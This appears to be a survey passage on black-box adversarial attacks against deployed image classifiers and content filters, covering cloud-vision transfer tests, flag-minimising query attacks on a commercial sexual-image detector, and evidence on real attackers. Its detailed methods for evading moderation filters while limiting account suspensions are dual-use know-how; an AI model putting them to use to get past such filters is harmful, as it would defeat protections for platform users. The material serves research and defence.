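In 2017, Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack on two of Clarifai's own products, which were in use, unlike the models that Papernot and colleagues had attacked a year earlier. One product recognised over 500 brands and the other over 10,000 celebrities. Clarifai returned a confidence score with each name, but the attack received only the top name. It succeeded if Clarifai returned a different name or none.

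Brendel and colleagues showed five examples for each model, on images reduced to 100 by 100 pixels, and gave no success rate, query count or cost. They found Clarifai harder to fool than ImageNet networks. The mean squared change was about 10⁻⁷ for a few images, such as one with a Shell logo, which is similar to ImageNet, but between 0.001 and 0.01 for most. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the larger figures mean a typical change of 8 to 25 levels per value on a 0–255 scale. These larger changes left slightly noticeable noise in some images.

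*Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (2022), which introduced DRA, attacked Google Cloud Vision without trial queries, using a ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Google's labels do not match the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the test treated labels with similar meanings as the same. The paper claims a high success rate, and its examples include a hamster and an arctic fox that the service labelled as corn.

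### Four cloud services

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger test in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*. They altered each of 200 ImageNet photographs from ten classes in 180 ways, combining nine white-box attacks with different surrogates. They then sent the resulting 36,000 images to Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu Cloud. To imitate an attacker with limited resources, they trained the surrogates on only about 500 images per class, though some started from weights pretrained on all of ImageNet.

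Even deciding whether an attack had succeeded was hard. For a photograph of a baseball, Rekognition returned "sports" at 91.7%, "sphere" at 86.7% and "baseball" at 78.9%, so a test based only on the top label would have treated a correct answer as an error. For a small image of the digit zero, it returned "text", "number" and "symbol". Services built for high-resolution photographs may not give meaningful answers for images as small as those in CIFAR-10.

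Mao and colleagues therefore matched each service's labels to ImageNet classes by hand. They ignored labels with a confidence below 50% for Google and Amazon, and below 10% for Alibaba and Baidu, which give many of their labels low scores. The next table shows how often no label for the true class remained and how often the service returned the same wrong label as the surrogate, averaged over all settings with a ResNet surrogate.

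| Service | True class missing | Surrogate's wrong label returned |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu Cloud | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| AWS Rekognition | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Alibaba Cloud | 6.4% | 9.7% |

These rates are far below the 73% that MI-FGSM reached between convolutional networks in the tests by Liang and colleagues. Part of the gap arises because the rates are averages over nine attacks, some of them weak. Some, such as DeepFool, look for the smallest change that fools the surrogate, and such changes rarely transfer. The regression that Mao and colleagues fitted to their results implies rates of about 31% on Google and 14% on Alibaba for FGSM with a surrogate trained from scratch. All nine attacks also predate the strongest transfer methods, so an attacker could probably do better against the same services today.

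The first column counts every altered image for which the service did not return the true class, but the service may have missed some of those classes without any attack. The second column's criterion is easier to meet than that of an ordinary targeted attack, because the surrogate chose the wrong label from only ten classes and the label counted even if the service also returned the correct one. Mao and colleagues present these matches as evidence against the earlier view that targeted attacks almost never transfer, but the easier criterion makes them weak evidence. They also warn against using their results to rank the services.

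Only some findings from ImageNet tests held up. FGSM beat its iterative version, PGD, by about 7 points, which fits the tendency of iterative attacks to overfit the surrogate. But simpler surrogates were not consistently better, and no architecture was best throughout. The ℓ2 norm of the perturbation predicted success much better than its ℓ∞ norm. This may also help explain FGSM's lead, because its perturbations have nearly the largest ℓ2 norm that an ℓ∞ budget allows.

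In a second task, Mao and colleagues tried to change the gender that a service assigned to a face. Google did not offer this function. On the other three services, the average rates ranged from 2.8% to 8.2% for women and from 3.6% to 11.7% for men, with Amazon lowest for both.

These figures are all out of date. Amazon states that its service keeps learning from new images, so the model may have changed even if the product name has not. The tests also cover only services that return labels. A multimodal model that describes an image in sentences needs a different definition of a successful attack, because it can describe a baseball correctly without using the word. The rates above therefore don't show how such models would fare in 2026.

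### When a flagged image costs more

The cloud services charge the same for every image, whatever the answer. A filter that looks for forbidden content is different, because the operator may suspend an account that keeps uploading such content. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, call a query flagged if the filter classifies the image as forbidden, and measure an attack by

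$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}}.$$

Here c₀ is the cost of any query, and c_flagged is the extra cost of one that the filter flags.

Score-based attacks do very badly on this measure because they start from the forbidden image itself, so the filter flags practically every query until the attack succeeds. Debenedetti and colleagues also doubt that any security filter would return its scores. A transfer attack can trigger a flag only with its final image. Decision-based attacks start from an image that passes the filter, but the filter still flags many of their later queries.

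The next table gives the median number of queries each attack needed on an ImageNet ResNet-50 to reduce the median perturbation to an ℓ2 norm of 10 or an ℓ∞ norm of 8/255. A query counts as flagged if the network returns the original label.

| Attack | Norm | All queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | ℓ2 | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| Boundary Attack | ℓ2 | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| Sign-OPT | ℓ2 | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
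| HSJA | ℓ2 | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HSJA | ℓ∞ | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS | ℓ∞ | 328 | 244 (74%) |

When an attack measures the distance to the decision boundary, it can trigger fewer flags by making more queries. If the boundary could be at any of 10,000 positions along a line, binary search finds it in about 14 queries, about half of which the filter flags. Starting at the end that passes the filter and moving one position at a time triggers only one flag but may take 10,000 queries. Moving 100 positions at a time and then searching the last gap one by one triggers two flags and takes at most about 200 queries. This is the "egg-dropping problem" that the paper's title refers to, where the goal is to find the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall while breaking as few eggs as possible.

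The same trick does not work for the one-query checks that HSJA and Sign-OPT use to estimate a direction, and the filter flags about half of those checks. OPT measures distances instead, which makes it the least efficient attack by total queries but the easiest to adapt. With one-by-one searches, OPT needed 686 flagged queries to reach a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 10, while HSJA needed 953.

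RayS benefits most in practice from being redesigned to avoid flagged queries. Debenedetti and colleagues' version reached a perturbation of 8/255 with 103 to 181 flagged queries in three tests, less than half as many as the original, but made two to three times as many queries in total. A compromise version made 44% fewer flagged queries than RayS and 8% fewer unflagged ones. It saves queries by ending a distance measurement as soon as the new direction is clearly better.

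### A commercial image filter

Debenedetti and colleagues then attacked an unnamed commercial detector of sexual images. They point out that earlier tests of label-only attacks on commercial systems had used only three to five images because of the cost. They used 200 ImageNet photographs that another classifier had labelled as sexual, so they did not have to collect new sexual images. The detector rated each image from 1 to 5, and they counted a 4 or 5 as a flag.

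| Attack | All queries | Flagged queries | Median ℓ∞ change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 225 | 172 | 32/255 |
| RayS adapted to avoid flags | 311 | 79 | 32/255 |

The detector was much harder to evade than the research models. A change of 32 brightness steps is about four times the usual ℓ∞ budget, and Debenedetti and colleagues describe it as noticeable. They suspect the image format made evasion harder, because the detector accepted only 8-bit images. RayS normally measures distances to about a quarter of a brightness step and progresses through many tiny improvements, most of which disappear when the values are rounded.

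The adapted attack made 86 more queries than ordinary RayS but triggered 93 fewer flags. Under the cost formula, it is the better attack if the penalty for a flag outweighs about one ordinary query. The detector's operator imposed no such penalty, so Debenedetti and colleagues estimated one from the published rules of social networks. At the time, Meta restricted an account for a day after seven violations. Under that rule, they estimated that attacking one image would use up 12 accounts with the adapted attack and 25 with ordinary RayS.

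*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert defenders, who can respond with rate limits, block lists and human review. The adapted RayS stays below that number, but its 311 images are all variants of one photograph, the pattern that query detectors look for. Debenedetti and colleagues did not include such a detector in their cost estimate.

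Under ℓ2, avoiding flags takes far more queries. On ImageNet, the adapted HSJA made about 36% fewer flagged queries than the original but about 1,400 times as many harmless ones. Based on the median query counts, the adapted attack is worthwhile only if a flag costs more than roughly 3,300 ordinary queries. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that a flag on a social network costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary query, so the adapted HSJA may or may not be worthwhile there.

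### Charging for both kinds of query

Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, argue that earlier work gave too little weight to unflagged queries. They estimate that the adapted HSJA makes about 10,000 queries for each one flagged. The ImageNet results of Debenedetti and colleagues imply a lower ratio, around 2,000 to one, but either would be hard to sustain from an account with a posting limit.

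Salmani and colleagues use the social network X as an example. It allows 2,400 posts a day, and they assume it suspends an account after ten violations. An attack with 100 flagged queries and a million harmless ones would lose 10 accounts to suspension, but would need about 400 accounts to post everything in one day within the limit. An attacker with a single account would have to post for over a year.

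Their framework lets the attacker choose a weight c for flagged queries, with harmless queries given a weight of 1. The search for the boundary then tests a point 1/(c + 1) of the way along the remaining interval, starting from the passing end. With c = 1, this is ordinary binary search. With c = 9, the attacker tests a tenth of the way along and expects to pass nine times out of ten. As c grows without limit, the method turns into the one-by-one search. At c = 1,000, the weighted query total for binary search was about 2.5 times that of this method.

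The framework also reduces the number of samples that the filter flags during HSJA's direction estimate. The attacker samples randomly around a point slightly inside the passing region instead of around the boundary. Because flags are rarer, each one is more informative. If 90% of the samples pass, the estimate gives each flagged sample nine times the weight of a passing one.

Salmani and colleagues tested these changes on 500 ImageNet images. With c = 1,000 and a total cost of 250,000, the median ℓ2 distance for HSJA fell from 23.7 to 12.3 on one network and from 22.5 to 10.7 on another. For CGBA, it fell from 10.0 to 6.2 and from 9.7 to 5.6 on the same networks. At c = 2, CGBA's results hardly changed. The new versions also beat the adapted HSJA when only flagged queries counted, which is the measure the adapted HSJA was designed for.

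Salmani and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, on ImageNet classifiers and CLIP. They did not attack a deployed service, and they leave multimodal chat models such as LLaVA to future work. The rounding that hampered RayS on the commercial detector could hamper these attacks too, since they also rely on finding the boundary precisely.

### Whether real attackers use these methods

Researchers ran all of these tests. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world attacks on machine learning, most of them from ATLAS, a list of cases kept by the research organisation MITRE. One of its categories covers academics who attack real or realistic systems without malice, and the review argues that it is often unclear who would want to carry out such attacks. This applies to most of the tests on cloud services. Few people would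 gain from making Rekognition overlook a baseball, although a filter for forbidden images is a more plausible target.

The best-known study of how attackers actually behave is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), whose authors include staff of Meta and the security company Norton. They examined, among other material, 100 "evasive" phishing pages and the entries to a 2021 anti-phishing contest, and concluded that abundant evidence points to attackers using simple tactics. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify a single real attacker who computed gradients.

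Newer work has not overturned this finding, but it has added little evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the finding for attacks on network intrusion detectors, but it cites the same study, so it is not independent confirmation. According to the paper, the most practical attacks in that field are blind changes that need neither queries nor knowledge of the model.

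The finding has two weaknesses. A successful adversarial image passes the filter like any harmless image, so it may never appear in incident records. RayS doesn't require an attacker to compute a gradient, so a search for attackers who compute gradients could miss the label-only methods that suit a filter best. The broader conclusion about simple tactics is more relevant because it covers every method in which an algorithm searches for the change to the image.

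A likely explanation is that attackers have little reason to put in more effort while simple tricks work. Some phishing pages imitate a company's logo with different capitals or a different typeface, which takes no surrogate and no queries. Against the commercial detector, even the adapted RayS needed 79 flagged queries to find a change, and people could see that change.

That could change as operators improve their filters. Google has added an image classifier to Chrome's phishing detector, which reports millions of phishing attacks a week, and Huang and Liang have tested whether attackers could evade it. Phishers have a financial motive that the people who tested cloud services lacked, so these attacks are more likely to appear against a detector like Chrome's than against a general image-labelling service.
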